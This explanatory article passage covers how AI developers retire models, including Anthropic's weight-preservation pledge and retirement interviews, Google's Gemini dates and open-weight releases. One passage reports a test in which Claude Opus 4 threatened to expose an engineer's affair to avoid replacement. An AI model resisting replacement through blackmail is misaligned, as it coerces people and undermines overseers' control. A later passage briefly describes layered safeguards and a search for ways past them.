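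Anthropic also retires models, but in November 2025 it promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to store a report of the interview with the weights. The report is meant to include any preferences the model expresses about future models, but Anthropic did not promise to act on them.

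Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that retirement does harm:

- Some users value the character of a particular model and lose it.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- A model that expects to be replaced may misbehave to prevent it.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

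The safety reason comes from experiments. In one fictional scenario from May 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a company and read emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new system shared its values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and reported that the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available.

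If a model acts this way because replacement looks final, then keeping its weights might reduce the motive. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the model knowing about the promise, believing it and caring whether its weights are kept. A model may also threaten the engineer just because the scenario seems to lead to a threat. A direct test would be to run the same scenario twice and mention the preserved weights in only one version.

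Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping secure copies in several places costs more, but still very little compared with keeping the model loaded on chips all year. Anthropic said it continues to retire models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with the number on offer.

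There are two sensible objections to Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights. Weights are valuable to thieves, and each model kept is another one to guard for decades. Also, if Anthropic failed or was sold, the new owners could presumably drop the promise, so an outside archive would be safer in that respect.

The promise by itself changes little for users. Subscribers can't use a model that is only kept in storage, and few of the #keep4o protesters had asked for long-term preservation. Anthropic's published minimum notice for developers has been 60 days, which is shorter than OpenAI's usual six months.

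### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic announced its deprecation on 30 June 2025 and retired it 189 days later, on 5 January 2026. In February it made an exception, letting paying Claude subscribers keep using Opus 3 and developers request access through the API. Anthropic said that many people inside and outside the company were fond of the model's character, and that it wanted to try ways of keeping old models available.

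Opus 3 was hardly retired in the ordinary sense, and its users got what GPT-4.5's users had wanted. But Anthropic didn't commit to doing the same for other models, and keeping one favourite available costs much less than keeping them all. OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 and o3 as legacy models for ten months or more, and the cost of doing that for every model would keep growing.

Anthropic also set up a blog for Opus 3, after the model expressed an interest, in its retirement interviews, in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested the blog and the model agreed. Weekly essays were planned for at least three months, and staff would read them before publication but not edit them.

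In an earlier interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were fairly neutral about its retirement, but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a support page. Both were good ideas whether or not the model really wanted anything.

### What a model's stated preferences show

It is hard to know what such an interview measures. A language model has learned from many human texts about ageing, death and farewells, and a question about retirement tends to prompt an answer in that style. Its developer has also trained its character, and a model trained to be gracious will probably be gracious about its own retirement. The answer would sound the same whether or not the model felt anything.

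The wording of the questions also matters. Opus 3 didn't propose a blog without help, and a model that tends to agree with people might have accepted a podcast just as enthusiastically. Interviewers could check for this by asking the same question many times in different words, including versions that favor the opposite answer, and by offering real choices. If a model kept choosing the same thing, the preference would at least be stable, though that wouldn't show that the model experiences anything.

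If developers publish the interviews, later models may also learn from them how a retiring model is supposed to talk, which would make their own answers less informative.

The argument for interviewing models anyway is that it takes little effort now and would be harder later. If researchers eventually find a better way to tell whether models have interests, they will have both the weights and a record of what each model said. The argument is weaker when acting on a preference is expensive or takes something from users. Giving a model a blog is harmless, but a stated preference to stay in service would be a poor reason to keep an unsafe model running.

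### Google's dates

Google's documentation for business customers has usually listed retirement dates for stable Gemini models that fall about a year after their release. For example, Google released one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2024 and retired it on 24 September 2025. In its 2025 developer documentation, Google promised at least two weeks' notice for preview models.

A retirement date set at launch is more useful for planning than OpenAI's two-generation rule, because it doesn't depend on when the next model arrives. A company can decide on the first day whether a year is long enough for its project. But the developer has to guess how long a model will be worth serving before anybody has used it much, so some dates will be wrong. Google has postponed some of its dates, which is better for customers than moving them earlier.

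Like OpenAI's API rules, these dates apply to developers and don't give users of the Gemini app a right to keep a model. A dated name also doesn't always guarantee a fixed model. In May 2025, Google redirected the name of a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version, and developers who had chosen the older one complained.

### Weights that nobody can take back

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has replaced the R1 reasoning model in its own app, but people who downloaded the January 2025 version can still run it. People who downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss models can also keep running them.

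A developer can also publish an old model once it is no longer commercially important. In August 2025, xAI published Grok 2, its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbade using it to train other models. The download was about 500 gigabytes, and running the model took eight powerful GPUs, so a university or a hosting company could run it but few individuals could at home. GPT-4.5 would probably be harder to run than Grok 2, because it was so expensive to serve.

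The main objection is safety, and it is stronger for open weights than for an old model that its developer still runs. OpenAI described several layers of protection for GPT-5.6. The model is trained to refuse certain requests. Separate programs check answers as the model writes them, and can pause an answer until a larger model has reviewed it. OpenAI can also look for suspicious patterns across an account. Only the refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy would lack the other layers.

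If OpenAI kept running o3 for a small group, it could put its newer checks around the old model. That would address much of the worry about outdated safeguards, though it would take some resources. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to search for general ways of defeating GPT-5.6's protections. It would be unlikely to repeat that search for every legacy model, so old models would remain less thoroughly tested against new attacks.

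### What OpenAI has said about its old weights

OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it will keep or release the weights of GPT-4.5 or o3. When it removed the original GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day. He made this friendly remark in a farewell post, without giving a date or conditions or mentioning other models.

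OpenAI probably still has both sets of weights. It needs o3's to serve API customers until at least 11 December, and deleting GPT-4.5's would save almost no money. A promise to keep the weights, like Anthropic's, would therefore cost OpenAI little and would assure researchers that it could reopen the models later. Releasing the weights is a much bigger step, which OpenAI has safety and competitive reasons to avoid.
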